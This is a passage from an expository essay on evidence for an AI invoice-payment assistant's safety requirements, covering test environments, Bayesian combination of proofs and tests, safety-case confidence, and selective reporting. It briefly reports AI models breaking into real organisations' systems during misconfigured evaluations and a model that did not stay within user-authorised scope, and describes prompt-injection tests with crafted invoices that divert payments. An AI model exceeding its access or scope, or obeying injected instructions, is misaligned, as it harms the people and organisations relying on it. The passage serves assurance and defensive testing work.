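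An end-to-end test usually replaces estimates built from component tests and benchmarks. If the company measures wrong payments in the assembled system, it no longer needs to multiply an extraction error rate by a review error rate, or to know whether the model's benchmark score predicts anything. The test can't confirm that the benchmark predicts failures, because a single system has the same benchmark score in the runs that fail and the runs that succeed. Checking that would require testing several systems on the same set of invoices. The end-to-end result is also narrower, since it applies only to this configuration and this kind of work.

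Reynolds accepts that his principle does not fill a gap in the theory of validity that Michael Kane developed for educational testing. Kane already requires an evaluator to set out and support every inference between a test score and its intended use, and a complete argument of this kind would include the connections between studies. Reynolds still defends the principle, arguing that Kane's advice about a chain's weakest link assumes that the inferences form a chain. With AI, different organisations often produce the studies separately and somebody assembles them later, so whether they connect needs its own check.

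This reply seems right, but it makes the contribution mainly practical. The five-field record gives evaluators a way to meet an obligation they already had.

### Qualifying the test environment

An end-to-end result is evidence about the invoice system only if the simulated bank, the reset procedure and the scoring scripts work. These are software too, and published benchmarks show how such software can fail.

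Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the tools in four agent benchmarks with the descriptions that agents receive. They confirmed seven defects among 34 tools that are supposed to change data. In one telecom simulation, a tool should refuse to add data to a suspended phone line, but the code for that check is inactive. When they called the tool, it added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. The benchmark's scoring would reward an agent for this and fail one that used a repaired tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so its effect on published scores is unclear.

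The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record. When an agent sends a correctly formatted request to change a record, the tool replies that the request succeeded but changes nothing. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper but not to the agent, and the scoring script accepts the reply as evidence of success. The success rate on these tasks therefore measures how often the agent sent the right request. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects to test their automatic checker, and it missed most of them, so the benchmarks may contain other undetected defects.

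A simulated bank with the same fault would confirm every payment without storing any, so it could hide a payment that the assistant sent twice. Before using the simulation, the testers should call each simulated tool directly, including with requests it should refuse, and compare the stored data before and after each call.

Scoring scripts can also introduce errors. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function altered the data it was scoring. Two simple checks would have caught the fault: scoring the same finished run twice and requiring the same verdict, and confirming after the session ends that the environment still holds the data the agent left. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) adds that the reference solution may be wrong. Faults can also favour the agent. Cao and colleagues found that quirks of the simulated customers in τ-bench produced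 accidental successes.

Even a working test environment differs from the live one. Hsu and colleagues want each result reported with a description of how closely the two matched, including in tools, data, permissions, response times and failure conditions. For R4, a test with a simulated bank that always answers within a second could not reveal a double payment caused by a slow reply.

The test environment must also be isolated from the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. The testers should therefore try to reach the real bank from the test system before the first run, and start only if the attempt fails.

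### The result for R4

The company runs the 7,200-euro test 60 times with the same invoice and the same configured system. The test passes 57 times and fails three times.

R4 allows no disagreement between the records, so a 95% pass rate is not enough to support it. The three failures might refute R4, but only if they come from the invoice system and not from the simulated bank or the scripts. The testers don't yet know the source, so R4 remains unresolved. They keep the logs and database snapshots from all 60 runs.

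## How much confidence a mix of methods adds

For R1, the company has a proof, a table of exact test cases and a nightly check of the ledger. Different methods should find different faults, so together they should give more confidence than any one alone. How much more depends on how much the faults they miss overlap.

### When methods miss the same faults

Suppose a code review misses 10% of the faults in the payment server and a test campaign misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the faults. If nobody knows how the misses are related, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events A and B:

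max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

At 0, the tests catch every fault that the review misses. At 10%, they catch none of them, so they add nothing to the review.

The figure for independence is often too low, because some faults are hard to find by any method. Suppose half of the server's faults are easy (the review misses 2% of them and the tests miss 4%) and half are hard (18% and 36%). The averages are still 10% and 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the two methods together miss

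0.5 × 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.36 ≈ 3.3%.

Engineers have met the same problem in redundant systems, which use different versions of a component so that one can cover for another's failure. Littlewood and Wright (2007) point out in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that independence has proved "extremely elusive" in these systems.

Methods also overlap when people derive them from the same document. The formula in the proof of R1, for example, misses payments that the assistant raises after approval. If the testers take their expected results from that formula, their tests will miss these payments too, and the proof and the tests will agree even though both are wrong. A tester who worked from the company's payment policy would probably have expected a refusal.

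The company can estimate how often the review and the tests miss the same faults by planting faults in a copy of the server. If the review misses 20 of 200 planted faults, the tests miss 40, and 14 of those faults are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 7%. That is three and a half times the 2% expected if the misses were independent. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the 7% is only a guide.

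### A test and a proof for the same claim

Littlewood and Wright study how much confidence a second method adds when both methods support the same claim. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. An expert has two arguments for the claim, called legs, each made up of evidence, assumptions and reasoning. In the testing leg, the system handles a long series of realistic demands without a failure, as judged by an oracle (a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct). In the proof leg, engineers verify the system against its specification. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested this pairing.

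Confidence here means the probability that the expert gives to the claim, and doubt is the remainder. To calculate them, Littlewood and Wright use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities directly behind it. Theirs has six:

| Variable | Question | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Is the specification correct? | – |
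| O | Is the oracle correct? | Z |
| S | How likely is the system to fail on a demand? | Z |
| V | Does the proof succeed? | S, Z |
| T | Do the tests finish without a failure? | S, O |
| C | Does the assessor accept the claim? | V, T |

The two legs are connected through the specification, Z. A mistake in it can mislead the people who write the oracle and also makes the system likely to be worse. The network includes two deliberately cautious assumptions, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes a proof against a wrong specification.

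One calculation shows how much the connection matters. The expert is 80% sure that the specification is correct. If it is, the system has a 50% chance of being perfect, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. The proof succeeds, and the expert assumes that no imperfect system can pass a proof against a correct specification. Three possibilities then remain:

- The specification is correct and the system is perfect (prior probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40).
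- The specification is wrong and the system is perfect anyway (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).
- The specification is wrong and the system is imperfect (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

Only an imperfect system can violate the claim, and before testing, about 37% of imperfect systems do. The system now passes 4,602 tests. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the tests rule out nothing, and the doubt is 0.16 × 0.37 / 0.60, or about 0.098. If the oracle is correct even when the specification is wrong, the tests rule out nearly all the bad systems, and the doubt is 0.00022. The doubt therefore differs by a factor of more than 400 between the two cases, although the evidence is the same.

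In less extreme cases, the gain from a second leg varies a lot. The table shows how much doubt remains in two of Littlewood and Wright's examples.

| Expert's starting beliefs | Proof only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification 80% likely to be correct, oracle 80%, both 70% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Specification 65% likely to be correct, oracle 50%, both 25% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |

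In the example with the lower starting beliefs, adding the proof to the tests cuts the doubt to little more than a third of what the tests alone leave. This is the paper's main evidence that a second leg can help substantially. But the remaining doubt, 0.045, is about three times the 0.014 that comes from multiplying the doubts left by each leg alone.

The example also starts from the unusual belief that the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%). Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite, that errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together. If the two are independent and everything else stays the same, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.069. An association of the same strength in the direction they expect gives 0.091, a modest improvement on 0.12.

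### How a successful proof can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a favourable result makes the expert less confident. The expert's confidence that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 is as follows:

| | No test results | 10,006 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% | 96.7% |

The proof helps if it is the only evidence. Added to the tests, it raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

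The reason is that a proof can succeed because the system is good or because the specification is wrong. This expert thinks that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification are perfect, and that imperfect ones almost never pass. The proof therefore has less than a 1% chance of succeeding if the specification is correct, but is certain to succeed if it is wrong. The expert puts the probability of a wrong specification at 0.04% after the tests, and the successful proof raises it to 3.7%.

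A wrong specification also undermines the tests, because this expert believes that the oracle would almost certainly be wrong too. Without test results, the proof is useful because it rules out many bad systems built to a correct specification. Once the tests have ruled those out, the proof adds little except the suspicion that the specification is wrong. A similar suspicion explains why, in conservative Bayesian inference, a long record without failures can lower confidence.

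Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens with real experts. They concede that some beliefs in the example look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. The assumption that every system passes a proof against a wrong specification is also strong. Software often fails to match a wrong specification, and then the failed proof reveals the error.

They found no example of the reverse, where clean tests lower the confidence gained from a successful proof. For the stronger claim that the system is perfect, they show that it can't happen. A perfect system never fails a test, so

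P(perfect | proof and tests) = P(perfect and proof) / P(proof and tests).

Without the tests, the denominator would be P(proof), which is at least as large. Clean tests therefore either raise confidence in perfection or leave it unchanged.

For R1, the obvious precaution is to check the specification and the oracle separately. An accountant who has never seen the formula could write down the correct outcome for 50 payment requests, and the engineers could compare these answers with the formula's. This would take an afternoon and check the assumption that both the proof and the tests depend on.

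### Combining many claims

A full assurance case has many more than two legs. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe how to use confidence in the evidence to calculate confidence in the subclaims, and then in the main claim. Assurance 2.0 is their method of building assurance cases. The assessor first establishes that the subclaims, if true, would prove the claim above them, and looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the argument may be wrong. The assessor quantifies confidence only in an argument that survives this scrutiny.

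Bloomfield and Rushby's older rules treated all sets of subclaims alike. The product rule multiplied the confidences. The summed-doubts rule added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 1. For ten subclaims at 95% each, the results are

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

Both figures are mathematically correct if the main claim holds only when all ten subclaims do. The 0.60 applies when the subclaims are independent, and 0.50 is the Fréchet lower bound when their dependence is unknown. But an argument often contains several subclaims because they support the same conclusion in different ways. Adding another such subclaim should raise confidence, whereas the old rules always lowered it and so penalised thorough arguments.

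Under the new method, the assessor decides how the subclaims are related and picks the matching formula. Bloomfield and Rushby consider all the scenarios in which the main claim would be false, and treat each subclaim as eliminating some of them. Below, c is the confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt.

Diverse subclaims support the same claim through different mechanisms. If their doubts (one minus the confidence in each) are independent, the assessor can multiply them to get the doubt in the claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code (code that should never run), and an automatic analysis of the program's text gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 99.5%. For two subclaims at 49% each, multiplying gives 74%, but without independence the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

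A contained subclaim eliminates only scenarios that another subclaim already covers, so it adds no confidence. The combined confidence is the highest confidence in any single subclaim. If a red team's search gives 90% confidence and a rerun of some of the same attacks gives 70%, the total stays at 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except to provide a cautious figure when the assessor can't justify assuming independence.

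If each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one component, the subclaims are partitioned. The assessor weights each confidence by that part's share of the total risk and adds the results. With 60% of the risk from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the total is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%.

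Cumulative subclaims depend on one another in sequence, and all of them must hold. The overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, consider whether a developer would take an AI system offline within a week if it enabled a new kind of cyberattack. The developer has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and then shut the system down. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, the overall confidence is about 22%. Adding up the doubts instead would give 115%, which would put the overall confidence at zero.

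Bloomfield and Rushby apply the formulas to the same three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (older rule) | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (older rule) | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Cumulative, with later steps at 0.89 and 0.95 if the earlier ones hold | Product of conditional confidences | 0.761 |
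| Partitioned, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | Weighted sum | 0.86 |
| Contained | Largest c | 0.9 |
| Diverse | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |

The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the formula, so the choice of formula can matter more than the evidence. Calling the subclaims diverse gives by far the lowest doubt, and a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to do so.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly guard against this with a sideclaim, a statement that the chosen formula is appropriate. The assessor multiplies the formula's result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In the unreachable-code example, 90% confidence that testing and analysis are adequately diverse and independent lowers the total from 99.5% to 89.5%. That seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%. If the two methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% confidence from testing, so a fairer figure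 would be 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

The formula for diverse subclaims can also count the same confidence twice. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident before seeing any evidence and is still 90% confident after the automatic analysis. The analysis has added nothing, so the combined confidence should stay at the 95% that testing gave. But multiplying the two doubts, 10% and 5%, would raise it to 99.5%. The formula is therefore safest when each confidence figure comes only from that method's own evidence.

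If subclaims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a belief network like the one for tests and proofs. No program can derive the network from the argument, because an assurance case doesn't record these dependencies. Formulas also can't fix mismatches between two studies, such as those Reynolds describes.

### An attempt with a frontier AI safety case

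The shutdown example comes from an argument that a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available) poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. Barrett and colleagues applied the older rules to a small fragment of that argument. The fragment needs seven confidence figures: three for the steps, three for the reliability of the evidence and one for the reasoning connecting them. To reach 95% confidence overall, each figure has to be about 99.3% under either rule, since 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993.

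They think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, given how poorly anyone understands frontier AI. A complete safety case has many more components, and even 95% might be too low for a serious harm.

The newer method doesn't raise the confidence in this fragment. Its steps are cumulative, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product is the correct formula and that the confidence in the three steps is about 22%. Raising that number requires better detection and shutdown procedures. The three steps may also share a budget and a team, so the later estimates are valid only if they already allow for that.

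Most of the input figures are expert judgements, which vary between experts. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with several language models in a Delphi exercise, a structured procedure for collecting and combining estimates. They argue that this is easier to repeat and could be more transparent. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and language models with similar training may make the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

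### The case against a single number

Some authors distrust any numerical confidence score because it looks more precise than the judgements behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. When Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the methods' own examples, many of the methods gave implausible results.

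Averages hide weak points. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and the twentieth has 5%, the average is 90.5%, and a manager who sees only the average would probably approve the system. Scores can also depend on how the assessor divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

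In another example, the argument for a system's safety is that engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system is safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. No sensible engineer would be that confident after learning that the list was almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject two of these arguments before anyone calculated a score, because no assessor would accept a subclaim as true with only 5% or 0.01% confidence in it. In the hazard example, their formula also gives 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and 0.009% when it almost certainly isn't. They consider the split into ten contrived, since each of ten smaller test campaigns would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign.

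The reply works for extreme cases but is weaker for a subclaim at, say, 70%, which an assessor might accept as true. With 19 others at 95%, the average is still 93.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the separate confidences would expose such a weak point, which is a reason to report them as well as the total. The splitting problem has a simpler answer. If the original subclaim carried half the weight, its ten parts should share that half, which keeps the total at 72.5%.

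Verbal descriptions can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a case where numbers misled. Managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Numbers seem most useful for comparing two versions of the same argument or showing which doubt matters most, because some errors in the inputs then cancel out. They deserve much less trust as a measure of absolute safety, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat them as a supplement to logical scrutiny. Barrett and colleagues would show an executive the confidence score in a diagram alongside the quality of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and the degree of scientific agreement. An executive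 who rejects combined scores could still use the diagram without the confidence score.

### When one failure blocks approval

Suppose we are 99% confident that the assistant meets each of R1, R2 and R4, but one crafted invoice has diverted a payment and so refuted R3. Averaging the confidence levels for all four requirements gives 74%, and a weighted average could be much higher if R3 had a small weight. Any such average is misleading because the probability that this version meets R3 is zero, however well it reads amounts.

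A failed "never" requirement should therefore block approval when three conditions hold:

- The failure is valid, meaning that the system caused it and not a faulty check.
- It occurred in the version that the company is about to approve.
- It falls within the use and conditions that the requirement covers.

The UK nuclear industry applies a comparable rule. According to Littlewood and Wright, it would not accept a failure in testing, whatever the statistics implied about the overall failure rate. R2 differs because one misread amount is compatible with a 1% limit.

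An unresolved "never" requirement also prevents approval for now. Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0 in treating a claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported while an objection to it is unanswered. Confidence figures for those claims are meaningless until someone settles the objection. For R4, the three failures in 60 runs are such an objection, so the 57 successes can't justify approval yet.

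If the company didn't want R3 to cover an attack that takes a skilled tester 100 hours, it should have named the attacker it wants to withstand in the requirement. A manager might be right that no real fraudster would make that effort, but weakening R3 after seeing the result would mean changing the standard to fit the system. The engineers can instead fix the weakness, and the company can then test the new version.

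The rule is only reasonable if companies reserve "never" for harms they won't accept. If the company had also required that the assistant never misspell a supplier's name, a single misspelling would stop a useful system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging small problems by their number and combined effect. Ten minor warnings from a program-analysis tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not, but any problem that is serious on its own needs fixing.

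### Choosing the next check

Since a blocked requirement rules out approval, the company should spend first on resolving the doubts that block the requirement. For the invoice assistant, that means finding out what caused the three R4 failures before paying anyone to label more invoices for R2.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a fuller order of work, starting with doubts about the reasoning itself and then moving to doubts that, if correct, would force the widest changes to the system. Those doubts come early because wide changes can make earlier test results worthless. If a successful attack would lead the company to switch to another language model, the red team should start before the testers measure the error rate on a thousand invoices.

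For the remaining doubts they calculate a score. With all weights set to 1, it is

score = (probability that the doubt proves correct + impact) / effort,

where impact is how much the confidence in the main claim would rise if someone refuted the doubt. In the shutdown example, one doubt is that novel attacks might go undetected for weeks. It gets (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Another is that staff might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure, and it gets (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

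The score is flawed because it adds probability to impact, and the impacts here are too small to affect it much. The doubt about detection would score 1.25 and still come first even if settling it had no effect on the main claim. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to try different weights for this reason. Multiplying probability by impact would be a simpler remedy, since a doubt with no impact would then score zero.

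Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that can help put a price on a check:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

P is the confidence that the assurance argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the company is 95% confident in its argument and expects to lose 2,000 euros a year to wrong payments if the argument holds, but 200,000 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 11,900 euros. If a check would let engineers find and fix problems that account for four of the five percentage points of doubt, the expected loss falls to 3,980. The check is then worth up to 7,920 euros in the first year. The result depends heavily on R₂, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate.

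The best method to add next is the one that finds the most faults the earlier methods missed, which is often not the one that finds the most faults overall. Suppose the code review has missed 10% of the server's faults, and the company can afford one more method. Method X misses only 20% of all faults, but 70% of those that got past the review. Method Y misses half of all faults, but only 30% of those that got past the review. Adding X leaves 7% of the original faults undetected and adding Y leaves 3%, so Y is the better choice here, although it would be a poor method to use alone.

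Improving an existing check can also raise confidence more than adding evidence of the same kind. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's belief networks, an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the oracle is poor. That chance falls to 13% if the engineers require good evidence that the specification is testable before they begin. The figures are invented, but a larger test campaign would still rely on the same poor oracle.

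Many developers have yet to try some kinds of test at all. The table shows what Dai and colleagues found in a May 2026 snapshot of the 157 open-source agent projects they studied. A project can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of test in the project's public files | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
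| Prompt-injection, jailbreak, adversarial or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In 45 projects, the reviewers saw a possible path from untrusted content, such as a web page, to a sensitive action. Of these, 39 had some kind of approval or authorisation control. But 97.8% of the projects that needed tests with hostile content had no such tests.

These figures count what developers put in public files, not how well the tests work, and developers may run other tests privately. Dai and colleagues used language models to help find relevant files, then checked the results by hand. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and many of them are coding agents. Still, the difference between 87.3% and 5.1% is large enough that a first prompt-injection test would probably reveal more for many teams than another batch of conventional tests.

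Dai and colleagues recommend that every high-risk route have a test that fails when someone removes the safeguard. For R3, the testers could take a copy of the invoice system, switch off the code that copies the account number from the supplier register, and send it invoices with hidden instructions. If every test still passes, the earlier clean results are no evidence that the safeguard works.

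## Why failed results should be kept

Confidence in a successful test should depend on how many times somebody tried. Suppose a vendor wants to show that its invoice assistant misreads fewer than 5% of invoices. The clean-record formula requires 59 invoices without an error for 95% confidence. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 5% passes this test on a single attempt with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

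Now suppose the vendor builds ten versions, all with a 5% error rate, tests each on 59 new invoices and reports only the passes. The chance of at least one reported pass is

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵⁹)¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

A vendor's report can mislead a buyer even if everything in it is true. Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that all the vendor's versions misread 5% of invoices or that they all misread 0.1%. If the vendor ran one test and reports a pass, the probability of the lower rate rises to 95%. If the vendor ran ten tests and reports one pass, it rises only to about 72%.

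Retesting a single version is just as misleading. An assistant with a 5% error rate would make about 30 errors in ten tests totaling 590 invoices, enough to reveal the error rate to anyone who saw all the results together. But a vendor who starts again after every error needs only about 390 invoices on average to get 59 correct in a row, which takes about two days at 200 invoices a day.

### What to log

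A reader can correct for the dropped failures only if the log contains enough detail:

| Log entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including abandoned ones | Readers mistake the best of ten tests for the only one. |
| The exact version tested | Readers can't tell ten tests of one version from one test each of ten versions. |
| Every change between attempts, to the system or the test | Readers can't tell a repair from good luck or an easier test. |
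| The stopping rule, written before the first run | Testers can stop when the results happen to look good. |

With this information, the buyer can ask for a stricter test. If the vendor has ten attempts, the buyer can require 103 clean invoices instead of 59. The chance that at least one version passes is then back down to 5% if every version has a 5% error rate.

It matters which version failed and what changed afterward, because a failure of version 3 is only weak evidence against version 10 if the engineers fixed something in between. But nine failures in a row still suggest that the team's versions usually fail, so a pass by version 10 may be luck.

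Testers should open each log entry before the test starts. If they write the log afterwards, they can omit a test with a bad result as easily as they could from the report. An entry opened in advance but left without a result prompts somebody to ask what happened.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard, which is influential in the AI industry, ranks models by a statistical score based on these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard using data on about two million comparisons. They found that some developers tested several private variants of a model at once and published a score only for the one they released. For the first three months of 2025, they counted 27 private variants from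 Meta, tested just before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

A variant's score depends on both its quality and some luck in the votes. The variant with the highest score has probably had good luck, so its score will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

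The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise.

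The operators seem right about the simulation, but the point about noise supports their critics, because a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise. The margins for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average. More votes per variant would reduce this gain, so the estimate is compatible with the operators' 11 points.

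Some of the gain may also be real, because private testing helps the developer release a better model if the variants differ in quality. LMArena considers that a good thing. It says any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to call the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. The selection effect doesn't bias the new votes, but if the score still includes the old ones, some of the bias remains. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves about three fifths of it.

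Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Simon Willison, commenting on his weblog, made a similar point about LMArena's first response, which was that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. He objected that hiding the other scores deprives the community of useful information about how well developers are doing. Fresh votes can't fix that, since they correct only the published score. (Both sides have an interest here. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own site.)

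### Unpublished drug trials

The best measurements of selective reporting come from medicine. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records on 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

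| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the published trials would have found that 94% were positive, but only 51% of all the trials were. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the complete data, and between 11% and 69% larger for individual drugs. The data can't show whether companies withheld the unpublished results or journals rejected them.

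Trials described as "not published" may still have appeared in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, counts 32 that had no article of their own. Of these, 23 appeared in combined articles and nine were completely unpublished. The combined articles rarely examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo, and only 5% of them reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. A software vendor can similarly hide a version that failed badly in March by reporting that its assistant read 99.2% of invoices correctly over the year.

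Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of negative trials, or 8% by the 2008 counts. The exaggeration of the average effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. Between the two groups of approvals, medical journals and US law began requiring trials to be registered and their results reported. These rules may well have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are too few to separate the causes.

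Turner and colleagues could measure the missing results only because companies seeking approval must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA. Without a similarly complete record of AI evaluations, nobody can calculate how many failed ones are unpublished.

### Other uses of a failure

Besides helping to correct bias, failures can show where a system stops being safe to use. Suppose the testers sample 473 invoices for R2, with one error allowed, and find 12 errors: 11 in the 60 paper scans and one in the 413 digital PDFs. The company could let the assistant handle PDFs and send scans to a clerk. It would still need a new test before claiming that the assistant meets the 1% limit on PDFs, because one error in 413 invoices doesn't quite show this at 95% confidence, and because the testers chose the boundary after seeing where the errors were.

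A failed case can also become a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. For a successful attack on R3, the testers would store the invoice, the state of the supplier register and the correct account, then rerun the case after every change. This is especially useful when a vendor updates the language model, because an update that improves most answers may undo an earlier repair.

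Other failures expose a mistaken assumption. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) describes software that links AI answers to evidence, and reports several of its failures. In one experiment, two methods had to distinguish sources that contradict a claim from sources that don't mention it. The score was the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. The experimenters had registered a minimum of 0.65, but both methods scored 0.008.

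A score of 0.008 means that the methods ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. They were detecting a real difference but scoring it in the wrong direction, whereas a score of 0.45 would have suggested that they were useless. One method was based on wording, and it may have ranked pairs backwards because a source that contradicts a claim usually shares many of its words.

Small failed tests can be informative too. One of Ozturk and Aydiner's designs succeeded in none of 15 cases. The clean-record formula also applies to a record without successes, and it puts the design's success rate below about 18% with 95% confidence. These results come from the developers' reports on their own product, and nobody has independently replicated them.

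A failed test can change what a company releases. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. If OpenAI had kept only the successful results, its records would have shown no reason to hold the model back.

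### Why a fix needs fresh cases

After a failure, engineers usually repair the system and run the same test again. A pass then shows that the known cases work but may reveal very little about new ones.

Suppose the assistant misreads 200 rare invoice layouts, each making up 0.01% of invoices, so the total error rate is 2%. A test with 473 invoices will find about nine of these layouts. The engineers add a special rule for each, run the same 473 invoices again and get a perfect score. But these rules reduce the total error rate only from 2% to 1.91%, so a new sample of the same size would contain about nine errors again.

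A better repair might correct all 200 layouts at once, for example by changing how the assistant locates the total. Both repairs would get a perfect score on the old sample, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Ozturk and Aydiner report this more general kind of repair. Their software had been cutting off text before it reached the language model, and in 118 of 221 selected cases the missing text contained the answer. After the repair, the text arrived in all 221 cases. That is good evidence that the engineers found the fault, but estimating how often text still goes missing in normal use would require cases that weren't selected this way.

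The old cases should stay in the regression tests, but the testers should draw a fresh sample of invoices to estimate the error rate. The engineers shouldn't see this sample before the test.

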